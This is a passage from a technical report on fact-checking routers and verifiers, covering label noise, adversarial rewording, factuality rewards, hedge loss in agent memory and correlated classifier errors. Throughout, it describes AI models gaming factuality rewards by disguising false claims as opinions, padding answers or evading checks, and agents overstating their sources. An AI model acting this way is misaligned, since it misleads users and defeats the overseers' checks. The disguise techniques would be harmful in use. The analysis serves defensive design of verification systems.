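Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Agreement between annotators on the English test set was only 0.43, about the same as in the first practice round of the Claimify study, and one person labelled the whole Ukrainian set. Two of the published Ukrainian examples report someone's opinion but have different labels. A sentence saying, in translation, that the vice-chancellor believes European regulation isn't coping is labelled "subjective", while one quoting Donald Trump on Europe's "big problem" with immigration is labelled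 "objective". A classifier can't learn a consistent rule from such pairs, and a router built on it would treat attributed claims unpredictably.

No newer edition of the task has updated these scores. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF 2026* lists three tasks: finding the scientific sources behind web claims, checking numerical claims, and writing fact-checking articles. All of them start after someone has decided what to check.

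### What attack research covers

All of these errors occurred on text that nobody had altered to fool a classifier. Nearly all attack research concerns verifiers, so there is little evidence of how much more often classifiers err when someone does alter the text. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 38 attacks on claims, of which 16 generate new sentences and 22 alter words or characters. The survey describes 32 of them as trying to change the verdict, six as trying to stop the system from finding evidence, and none as trying to stop it from selecting the claim for checking.

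This gap exists partly because the survey leaves out attacks on general text classifiers, and a router is usually a text classifier. Evidence on those attacks would probably be more relevant to routing than most of the 38.

The types of attack suggest where a router might be weak. Misspellings defeat exact keyword matching but often not n-gram matching, while synonyms can defeat both. Replacing a name with a general term, such as "university" for "Harvard University", may make a claim look too vague to check. Conversational rewriting is probably the most serious threat, because the result reads naturally and resembles the small talk that routers let through unchecked. Heavily garbled text is less useful to someone spreading a falsehood, since readers have to understand the claim.

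In one benchmark the survey covers, typos, phonetic misspellings and added phrases with no content were especially disruptive to both older verifiers and those based on large language models. Published defences address only 10 of the 38 attacks on claims, and they protect the verdict or the search for evidence, not the decision to check a claim.

### ClaimBuster's attempt at adversarial training

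ClaimBuster's developers warned in a 2020 paper, *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*, that synonyms could be used against their public service. The paper also introduced a training method that sounds like a defence. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. During training, the method shifts those numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to give the right label anyway.

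Adversarial training, which slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word, was used to stop the model from memorising a small dataset of 9,674 sentences from US presidential debates. It raised the average F1 score from 87.8% to 88.7%, but the share of check-worthy sentences that the model missed also rose slightly, from 16.2% to 16.7%. The developers left defence against real attackers to future work, and the 2025 survey lists no defence for claim detection by them or anyone else. These small shifts are also a much milder change than rewriting a sentence as a fond memory.

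The paper's comparison of training labels may matter more for routers. The developers trained the same model on two sets of labels and tested both versions on 7,079 sentences from the 2019 CheckThat! competition, of which 136 were check-worthy. The version trained on ClaimBuster's labels missed 43 of the 136. The version trained on the competition's own labels missed 133 but was still 98% accurate, because almost all the sentences needed no check.

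The competition counted a sentence as check-worthy only if one organisation, FactCheck.org, had checked it. Fact-checkers have time for only a few claims, so most "not check-worthy" labels meant only that nobody had had time to check the sentence. A model trained on these labels learns to let almost every claim through unchecked. Any developer who builds training labels from past checks could repeat this mistake, including one who trains a router on that router's own earlier decisions.

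### Why small shifts matter near a threshold

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The study tested 11 open models on whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. Another model had rewritten each claim in several styles, such as more fluent, more persuasive or more cautious, with instructions to keep the facts the same. In a separate test, the rewriting model inserted a single word such as "approximately" or "noteworthy".

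Most models were about as accurate on the rewritten claims as on the originals. The exceptions included Gemma 4 31B, which judged a claim correctly against both supporting and refuting evidence 61% of the time before cautious rewriting and 56% after.

The probabilities were less stable. Wu and colleagues asked each model ten times and took the share of "supported" answers as its probability. In all 11 models, cautious wording raised that probability by 2 to 9 percentage points for claims the evidence refuted. Inserting a single hedge raised it by 1 to 4 points.

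Some of this shift is reasonable, since "about 30%" is easier to support than "30%". But in a test on one model, the shift persisted after the researchers removed rewrites that hedged numbers or comparisons. Human judges found the meaning unchanged in 78% of the remaining cautious rewrites they assessed, so real changes in meaning could still explain part of the shift.

Accuracy held up because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where a shift of a few points doesn't change the verdict. Verdicts flipped in 2 to 17% of cases, depending on the model and style, but the flips largely cancelled out. Some would probably have happened even if the researchers had repeated the original wording.

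A router also turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision, so a small drop in score changes the outcome only for requests near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, like Sentinel's, a request that scores 0.63 skips verification if its score falls by 0.05, while one that scores 0.95 is still verified. If 4% of the requests that need a check score between 0.60 and 0.65, a drop of 0.05 would raise the miss rate by four percentage points, from 8% to 12% in the earlier example.

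The study measured verifiers, so it doesn't show whether cautious wording lowers a router's score. It probably would if the router had learned to associate hedges with opinions. The rewriting also wasn't designed to fool anyone, and an average understates what a determined person can do, because they need only one wording that works. If each rewording independently had a one in ten chance of changing the decision, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time.

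Routers with more extreme scores are harder to move in this way. ClaimBuster's 2020 model gave most sentences scores near 0 or 1, whereas its predecessor's scores were more spread out. But a router with extreme scores can also be badly wrong. If it gives a disguised claim a score of 0.01, the developer can't catch that claim even by lowering the threshold to 0.1.

### Do larger models route better?

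A large language model can follow a written definition of a claim, so it should depend less on the style of its training examples. In Bell's comparison of six systems, a router built on GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy on tweets, at 68%. Its accuracy on the speeches, debates and published claims was 82.4%, lower than BERT's 91.7%.

Accuracy is again a poor measure of how many claims a router misses. The GPT-3.5 router had the best accuracy but missed 5.6% of the tweets with claims, while BERT missed almost none because it flagged nearly everything. The published rates imply that GPT-3.5 left about 109 tweets unflagged and that about 32 of them contained a claim, a false-omission rate of 29%.

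Its instructions, which came from Factcheck-GPT, may have contributed. They include five examples with the correct answers, which label "I think Apple is a good company" as not worth checking and "Friends is a great TV series" as worth checking. Evidence can't settle either statement, and the most obvious difference between them is "I think". The examples could therefore teach a large model to rely on "I think", the same cue that disguises a false date as an opinion.

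The comparison of claim extractors on Copilot answers also suggests that the instructions affect how many claims are missed, since all six methods used GPT-4o but their miss rates differed widely. In the restyling study, Wu and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how far its probabilities shifted. Within one family, Qwen3-VL, the larger models reacted more to cautious and persuasive wording.

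In the CheckThat! results from Ruggeri and colleagues, large models did best when combined with small classifiers, as the team that won in Arabic and Polish did. The English winner used a small model with added statistics about word use.

Most of these models are old. Current ones are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and with suitable instructions they would probably find the date in "It's a shame that Paris only finished the Eiffel Tower in 1950". But GPT-6 Luna's uneven results on company filings suggest that newer models still need testing on each kind of text. None of these studies measures how often a current leading model sends the same claim to verification in plain and in disguised wording.

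Latency also limits the use of large models as routers. A full HaluGate check takes about 63 ms once the evidence is available, and a large model would probably take longer than that to decide whether to run it. A developer using HaluGate would therefore do better to check everything. A large-model router makes more sense ahead of a slow verifier like VeriScore.

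## How training and multi-step work let unchecked claims through

Developers also use verifiers like VeriScore to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score covers only the claims an extractor finds, training also favours wording the extractor misses.

Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower contains ten factual claims, seven of them true. If the reward is the share of checked claims that are true, the answer earns 7/10 = 0.70. If the model rewords the three false claims as opinions and the extractor skips them, the reward rises to 1.00, even though the model has corrected none of them.

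Training can teach a model to evade fact-checking without the model planning to. Suppose it writes eight answers to the same prompt. Seven score 0.70, and one, which happens to introduce its doubtful dates with "I've always felt that", scores 1.00. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's score with the group's average, here about 0.74. It makes answers like the eighth more likely and answers like the other seven slightly less likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model could learn to use the phrase regularly.

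The incentive to hide claims also applies to claims that are probably true. Hiding a claim raises the expected score whenever that claim is less likely to be true than the others are on average. If the rest of the answer scores 0.90, for example, hiding a claim with an 80% chance of being right raises the expected score.

### What models learn from factuality rewards

No published experiment seems to have measured whether such a reward teaches a model to disguise claims as opinions, so that step is an inference from the scoring rule. But experiments have found several other ways models raise a factuality score without giving better answers.

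Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model with rewards from a faster version of VeriScore. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often a judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
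| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision (share of claims supported) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision made the answers more accurate but less useful, and adding a reward for detail made them even less useful. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied "an immigration attorney" and then listed correct facts about immigration law in general. Chen and colleagues also warn that precision rewards tend to shorten answers, but the answers in this comparison didn't get shorter, and the number of supported claims rose.

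*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained the same small model separately with this method and each of four others, though it gave Chen's method only a tenth of the original training. Among the models that wrote full-length biographies, 36 to 46% of the biographies contained true claims that didn't address the request.

One of the five methods, FAITH, relies on quiz questions with short answers, and the model it produced often replied to general instructions without making any claims that VeriScore could check. The model's average precision was 10% when those replies were scored as zero and 78% when they were excluded. A developer who used the 78% figure would think that training had worked.

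An older trick is to pad an answer with trivial facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models could reach a precision above 80% by repeating such facts, for example that a professional footballer plays football. They propose a filter that removes repeated claims and gives more weight to informative ones. The filter works only on claims that the extractor has already found, so it can't help with disguised claims.

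In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict while training a customer-support agent that now handles live requests. They compared a reward for precision with one for coverage, meaning how many of a human operator's verified facts the agent's reply included. When they trained the agent on precision alone, only 62% of its replies addressed the customer's need, and a judge flagged 25% of its answers for unsupported statements or broken rules. Training on coverage alone raised these figures to 87% and 77%. They describe the precision-trained agent's behaviour as consistent with evasion.

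Rewarding models for including content can have the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored answers against checklists that mostly rewarded inclusion. Answers became longer and denser with claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose. How a reward distorts answers therefore depends on what it leaves out.

### When a reward pays for something it can't check

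*Honesty Is a Race* studies a simpler version of the problem. A model reads a short program and answers "buggy" or "correct". If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input that makes the program fail, and a checker runs the program on that input. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so training always rewards the answer "correct" without a check, even when the program is buggy.

Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked answer, *r* the payment for an input that exposes a bug, and *p* the share of the model's attempts that succeed. An honest attempt earns *p* × *r* on average, so it pays better than bluffing when

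*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

The paper tested this threshold in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and two code models. It defines collapse as a model giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. No run above the threshold ended in collapse.

At 0.95, just below the threshold, four runs on logic puzzles fell to between 6 and 48% honest but recovered to between 68 and 85%. Practice had made the model better at finding valid proofs, so honest attempts became worthwhile. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, and honesty collapsed in all four. A simple classifier could still separate the two kinds of puzzle using the collapsed models' internal activations, so the models had kept the information they needed to answer honestly.

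In a precision reward, a claim that the extractor ignores effectively gets the average score of the other claims, whether or not it is true. If that average is 0.90, a claim disguised to avoid extraction is certain to score 0.90, while a plainly worded claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Plain wording therefore raises the expected reward only when the claim has more than a 90% chance of being true. The paper didn't test wording, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that developers should check how their reward scores statements that can't be verified.

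Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) directly measured the damage from flawed verifiers in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their model explained the decisions of access-control rules simple enough for a program to list every valid reason. They trained it against several flawed verifiers while the program scored the same answers in the background.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the reasons were sufficient and ignored superfluous ones. The score it gave reached 0.94, but the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight features when three were enough. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. The amount of damage varied when the researchers changed the model and software, but all ten repeat runs showed some.

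Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores answers above their true value, as the precision reward does when it gives the reworded ten-claim answer 1.00. They also found a warning sign that a developer can look for before training. When given pairs of explanations of known quality, the verifier that ignored superfluous reasons ranked the worse one higher 21% of the time. A developer could run the same test with pairs of answers that differ only in whether a false claim is stated plainly or disguised.

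### Repairs and what they leave open

Chen and colleagues' repair adds rewards for detail and relevance:

*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *J*

*T* is the number of claims the verifier checks, and *F* is the number it finds supported. *J* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* are weights. The core of Stoianov and colleagues' final reward is *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*), where *p* is precision and *c* is coverage.

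The table applies both of them to the ten-claim answer, assuming its claims concern the same ten facts as a verified reference answer. It uses *λ* = 0.1 and leaves out the judge.

| What the model does with the three false claims | Precision | Precision and detail | Precision and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them as they are | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Deletes them | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Rewords them as opinions | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
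| Corrects them | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

With either repair, correcting the errors gets the highest reward, which isn't true with precision alone. But a model often can't correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, and then rewording the claim still gets a higher reward than leaving it where the extractor can find it. Both formulas also give rewording and deletion the same reward, since the extractor finds seven claims either way. The judge in Chen's reward might even score the reworded answer higher because it looks more complete.

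Stoianov and colleagues limit the reward for saying nothing checkable by capping the precision of a reply without factual claims at 0.6. The cap would not apply to a reply with one safe factual claim and several disguised ones. The final tests also covered unsupported statements only in answers, and nobody examined the agent's clarifying questions for unsupported presuppositions, such as the second bonus in "Did your second bonus arrive late?"

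*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to penalising evasive wording itself. It trains a model to describe images, and anticipates that the model may avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". Its judge counts a hedge as an error if the image is clear. The training program also counts ambiguous phrases and multiplies the reward by

exp(−*c* × max(0, *n* − *n*<sub>free</sub>))

where *n* is the number of such phrases, *n*<sub>free</sub> an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and *c* the strength of the penalty. With *c* = 0.1, five phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 39%. When the judge finds nothing to compare, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks. Like any keyword rule, the phrase count misses hedges that aren't on its list.

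### Evasive hedges and honest ones

The allowance matters because users need honest hedges. A hedge is well calibrated if the claims that carry it are true about as often as it suggests. "Probably" is informative if a model uses it for claims that turn out to be true seven times in ten, but not if the model adds it to everything, including dates it has just looked up. In that case, the word only helps the model avoid the checker.

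Checking hedged claims also helps tell these cases apart. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes a research agent that attaches confidence scores to sections or individual assertions of its reports, which makes such a check easier. A reward could then subtract (*c* − *o*)² for each claim, where *c* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence. It could still avoid the penalty by omitting the claim, so the reward also needs a coverage term.

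*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that when training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing is never worse than abstaining, even when the honest reply is "I don't know". The usual fix is to subtract a penalty *λ* for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds *λ* / (1 + *λ*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

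If the penalty for wrong answers is too large, a model learns to say it doesn't know even when it could answer correctly. *Honesty Is a Race* tested this on a model that solved about 70% of a set of school maths problems. By the formula, the model should keep answering while the penalty is below about 2.3. It still kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9, it was attempting at most a fifth of the problems by the end of two runs. Developers who want a model to express doubt honestly therefore have to consider its actual success rate when setting the penalty.

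### How a claim loses its hedge

An agent that works in several steps can turn a doubtful claim into a confident one without any pressure from training. Suppose it reads a travel blog while preparing a report on Paris.

| Step | Text | What the rewrite lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A guide told us the Eiffel Tower may have opened in 1950. | |
| Summary | The Eiffel Tower may have opened in 1950. | The source |
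| Memory entry | Eiffel Tower opened: 1950 | The doubt |
| Final report | Since opening in 1950, the Eiffel Tower has drawn millions of visitors. | Any sign that the date is a claim of its own |

A router that exempts hedged statements would let the summary through unchecked. If the system routes only text that users see, nothing checks the memory entry. The router may well send the final sentence to the verifier, but if the verifier uses the agent's own memory as its reference text, it will approve the date, just as it would if the reference were a planted web page.

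Small losses add up over several steps. If each of the three rewrites independently kept a hedge 80% of the time, only 51% of hedges would reach the report.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often research agents draw stronger conclusions than their cited sources allow. A judge model compared each conclusion with evidence for and against it from all the pages the agent's report cited. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions it rated as materially overstated ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

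Agents overstate conclusions partly because they open few of the pages they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, otherwise relying on search results. When the researchers supplied the full pages and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone reduced the share much less.

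Ordinary summarising has the same effect. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), an earlier study cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly.

Memory software can remove all the doubt from a claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that rewrite conversations as short facts for later use. In ten trials each, both products always turned a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion into a confident statement that the colleague was an administrator, while a store that kept the original words never did.

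An agent then used such statements to decide access requests. When its prompt contained the false, unhedged statement that the colleague was an administrator, five models each wrongly granted 81% of requests. When the statement included "probably", they granted between 0 and 40%. Naming a source made little difference for four of the five models. These were small, artificial tests, but they suggest that dropping a hedge from a claim can change what an agent does as well as what it writes.

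This can also happen when nobody plants a false remark. In another test, the promotion had been real, but the company later reversed it in a conversation the agent never saw. Both products kept the old fact without indicating its age, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of requests.

### Labels that travel with a claim

A provenance label records where a claim came from and how certain it was. Kwon's later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), tests a format with four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the date when it was true. For the blog's claim, the label would list the guide as the source and mark the date as unverified.

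Kwon wrote 60 claims both in this format and as ordinary sentences with the doubt in brackets, and had two models compress them under tight length limits. A reader model then checked the compressed versions for any remaining sign of doubt.

| Model | Doubt survived in labelled fields | Doubt survived in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 41% |

Making the bracketed note longer didn't help, so the label's extra length doesn't explain the improvement. The format worked worst when sources disagreed, because a single field had to hold two attributions. Even with labels, much of the doubt disappeared, and on Haiku more than two-thirds did. A safer design would probably keep the label in a separate database field that the compressing model can't edit.

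Software can also compare each memory entry with its source before saving the entry. Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) does this mostly with word lists, and flags missing hedges, sources, dates and conditions. If it can't match an entry to any sentence in the source, it marks the entry "uncheckable" rather than passed. On mem0, it flagged five of eight entries based on hedged hearsay. It can also trace a claim through several versions to find the rewrite that dropped the hedge.

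The word lists, like a keyword router, have trouble with paraphrase. On expert-annotated text, they found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Content the model adds may be a bigger problem than lost hedges. In Kwon's hand-labelled sample, 27 of 29 bad entries contained something the model had made up or inferred, which a search for missing words can't detect.

Labels also need something that acts on them. In Kwon's access test, tagging the memory "unverified" reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28 and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the models then refused to decide even when the memory was right. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), software uses source labels to decide what enters the main memory. In its synthetic test, the source label alone gave perfect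 accuracy. Real labels will be less reliable, but a program that enforces a label is probably safer than a model that only reads it.

A citation is a weaker label because it names a source without showing that anyone checked the claim against it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their citations usually led to working, relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities it measured. A router shouldn't treat a citation as evidence that a claim has been checked.

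### Routing a claim again when it is reused

A decision to let a claim through unchecked can be reasonable at first and wrong later. For example, a date in a joke may not need checking until an agent copies it into a travel guide. The system should therefore decide again whether to route a claim to verification each time the agent reuses it.

To do that, it has to store the original sentence with the claim, along with its source, its date and the result of any earlier check. "Passed through unchecked" has to be a separate result from "verified". When the agent reuses the claim, the software can send it to the verifier if any of these conditions holds:

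- No component has checked it before.
- The new wording is more confident than the original.
- The fact may have changed since the last check.
- A mistake would matter more in the new setting.

Most reused claims need little extra checking. The tower's opening date won't change, so one check against a good source can be enough for every later report that states it in equally strong terms. A colleague's access rights can change overnight, so an agent should look them up each time.

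The choice of evidence matters as much as the decision to check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to find which part of a research agent introduced an error. Its annotators compare each sentence of a report with the texts its writer received, such as a plan and other agents' research notes, to see whether the writer changed something. But if a research note had already omitted the blog's "may have", they would count the matching sentence in the report as faithful. A verifier has to check the blog to find the missing hedge, and another source to find that the date is wrong.

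A second source also solved the problem in Kwon's access test. Once the agent could consult a reliable staff directory, the three models tested never wrongly granted access and still approved the legitimate requests. The directory was correct by design, so the result doesn't cover cases where both sources are out of date.

None of these studies includes a verification router or measures how many missed claims a second routing decision would catch. The case for a second decision is an inference from how often hedges disappear between steps. Even with a second decision, a router that misclassifies the final report's wording as harmless background will pass the claim through again, unless the stored label forces a check.

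## Redundant classifiers and safe defaults

A classifier that misreads a claim once will probably misread it again when an agent reuses the claim in similar words. A second classifier with different weaknesses might catch the error. In the simplest design, the system sends a claim to verification if any classifier flags it.

### How often two classifiers miss the same claim

If one classifier misses a share *m*<sub>1</sub> of the items that need a check and another misses *m*<sub>2</sub>, the share that both miss is

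*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

The correlation *ρ* measures how much the two classifiers' misses overlap. When *ρ* is 0, their misses are independent and only the first term remains. At 1, they miss exactly the same items, and the second classifier adds nothing.

If two classifiers each miss 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will miss the same item 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate rises by 3.7 percentage points to 4.3%.

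A second classifier also increases false alarms, because either classifier can raise one. If each has a 7% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.93² ≈ 13.5%. The table applies these figures to the earlier 10,000 requests, half of which need a check.

| | One classifier | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed claims | 400 | 32 | 216 |
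| False alarms | 350 | 676 | 513 |
| False-omission rate | 7.9% | 0.7% | 4.6% |

The last column contains fewer false alarms because it assumes they are correlated to the same degree. Under that assumption, the second classifier prevents about 1.13 misses for each extra false alarm, whatever the correlation. A highly correlated classifier therefore adds no more false alarms per miss prevented than a less correlated one, but it changes few results and uses just as much computing power.

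The same calculation applies to the finance rule, which required both a fact-check label and a keyword. If either one were enough and their errors were independent, the rule's miss rate would fall from 17% to 0.8%.

### How much language models' errors overlap

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between two verification routers. The closest evidence comes from language models on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The last column of the table below shows what each correlation would mean for two routers that each miss 8%.

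| Study | Models compared | Correlation of errors | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | A leading commercial model and a small open one | 0.07 | 1.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 2.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues | One base model, trained twice with different random seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 3.3–3.5% |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 3.5% |
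| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 4.8% |

The three models in the last row come from different companies and were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli's figure is an average over pairs whose values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Some of the errors behind it may also be defensible answers, since two-thirds of the test items came from the groups on which people disagreed most.

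Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than a designer might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

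*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests this happens because companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Errors in numerical answers are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' rough numerical estimates had errors so similar that 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. These last two correlations concern the size of errors, so they don't belong in the joint-miss formula.

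The low correlation in the table's first row also needs careful interpretation, because the small open models were wrong about a third of the time. Pairing a judge that errs 8% of the time with one that errs 34% of the time, at a correlation of 0.07, gives a joint error rate of 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. Adding a weak classifier whose errors are less correlated with the first can therefore reduce joint errors more than adding a second strong one, as long as the system can tolerate the weak classifier's false alarms.

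### Voting and adding a third classifier

Most of this research concerns majority votes, which fail when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A router that runs a check whenever any classifier flags an item could benefit from that lone correct model, which a vote would ignore, but it would also act on every false alarm. If 15 classifiers each wrongly flagged 7% of the items that need no check, and their errors were independent, at least one classifier would flag 66% of those items. For this reason, a designer can realistically use only two or three classifiers.

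The pairwise formula can't determine how often three classifiers all miss the same item. If each classifier misses 8% of items and each pair misses 4.3% in common, all three could miss anywhere from 0.64% to 4.3%. At the upper end, the third classifier misses every item that the other two both miss, so adding it catches nothing more.

Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and finds that real models tend to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a standard model based on those correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true ratio is uncertain. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. A developer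 with three or more classifiers should count how often all of them miss the same claim instead of estimating this from pairwise results.

### When someone chooses the wording

The miss rates and the correlation are averages over ordinary traffic, and someone trying to evade the router doesn't send ordinary traffic. For example, two classifiers might each miss 4% of plainly worded claims and 84% of claims disguised as fond memories, with independent errors within each type of claim. If 5% of claims are disguised, each classifier misses 8% of all claims, and 3.7% get past both.

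That joint rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, although the classifiers have nothing in common except that both are more likely to miss claims with the same wording. If someone sends only disguised claims, both classifiers miss 0.84² = 71% of them. Adding the second classifier therefore lowers that person's chance of success only from 84% to 71%, while a test on ordinary traffic would show misses falling by more than half.

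Redundancy does help against someone who rewords a claim at random. In the earlier example, each rewording had a one in ten chance of getting past a single classifier, so the chance that at least one of ten rewordings succeeded was 65%. If each rewording has to get past two classifiers, that chance falls to 10% when their errors are independent and 43% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

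A shared base model could make such attempts easier. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that altered images designed against a public foundation model also fooled image models built on it. The images also harmed some models with a different base. The study didn't test text classifiers, but its results are a reason not to assume that training two classifiers for different tasks will keep one trick from fooling both.

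### Making the errors differ

The most obvious way to make two classifiers err on different inputs is to train them on different data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from only the random starting values to the dataset itself. The more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. In a router, the first classifier could learn from ordinary prompts and the second from pairs of prompts that make the same request with and without a factual question.

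Changing the model family has a smaller and less reliable effect. On a mix of tasks, Chen measured average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. For two routers that each miss 8% of cases, that difference would lower the joint miss rate only from 4.5% to 4.0%. The gap in correlations almost vanished on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset and fewer on another. On the second dataset, using a different style of prompt made no measurable difference.

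Giving the classifiers different text to read is probably more effective. A classifier that reads the answer can catch the grandfather's date in the bedtime story, and one that also reads the question can catch the 1950 date implied by the reply about two world wars. But the system then has to wait for the answer before it can decide to skip the check.

A system can also run one classifier on the original sentence and another on a plain restatement of it. The restatement removes the cue that misled the first classifier, and classifying the original protects against a restatement that drops part of the claim. Both classifiers may still fail if the restating model leaves out the claim entirely.

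*vLLM Semantic Router*, by contrast, describes classifiers that share a single base model to save memory. Each task adds only a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, so six classifiers need about a sixth of the memory they would otherwise take. Sentinel, the topic classifier and the classifier for attempts to bypass safety rules all use this base model. A developer who uses the topic classifier as a backup for Sentinel therefore gets two classifiers that process text with mostly the same parameters.

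The router's adapters share a base model, which may correlate their errors, but nobody has published a measurement. The nearest comparison is two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from one base model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The correlation between the adapters could be lower because they learn different tasks from different data, while the judges learned the same task. HaluGate's detector, which is meant to check the answer, is in the same model family, so wording that confuses Sentinel might also confuse the detector.

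The project does recommend redundancy elsewhere in the router. To catch attempts to bypass safety rules, it combines a trained classifier with a method that compares each message with two lists of examples, one of known attacks and one of normal requests. The second method flags a message that is closer to the attacks than to the normal requests by a large enough margin, and it can search the whole conversation for attacks. Either method can trigger a response. A developer could use the same design for fact-checking, with disguised claims on one list and genuine opinions on the other, and compare messages using an embedding model from outside the family.

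Some verifiers already mix methods in this way. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* describes a production system that combines a tool for recognising names, a test of whether the evidence supports a statement, and a detector that marks unsupported passages.

### AFaCTA's three prompts

Classifiers that disagree also reveal which items are doubtful. AFaCTA, from Ni and colleagues, uses this to decide which sentences human experts should label. It puts each sentence to the same language model in three ways:

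1. The model says directly whether the sentence contains verifiable information.
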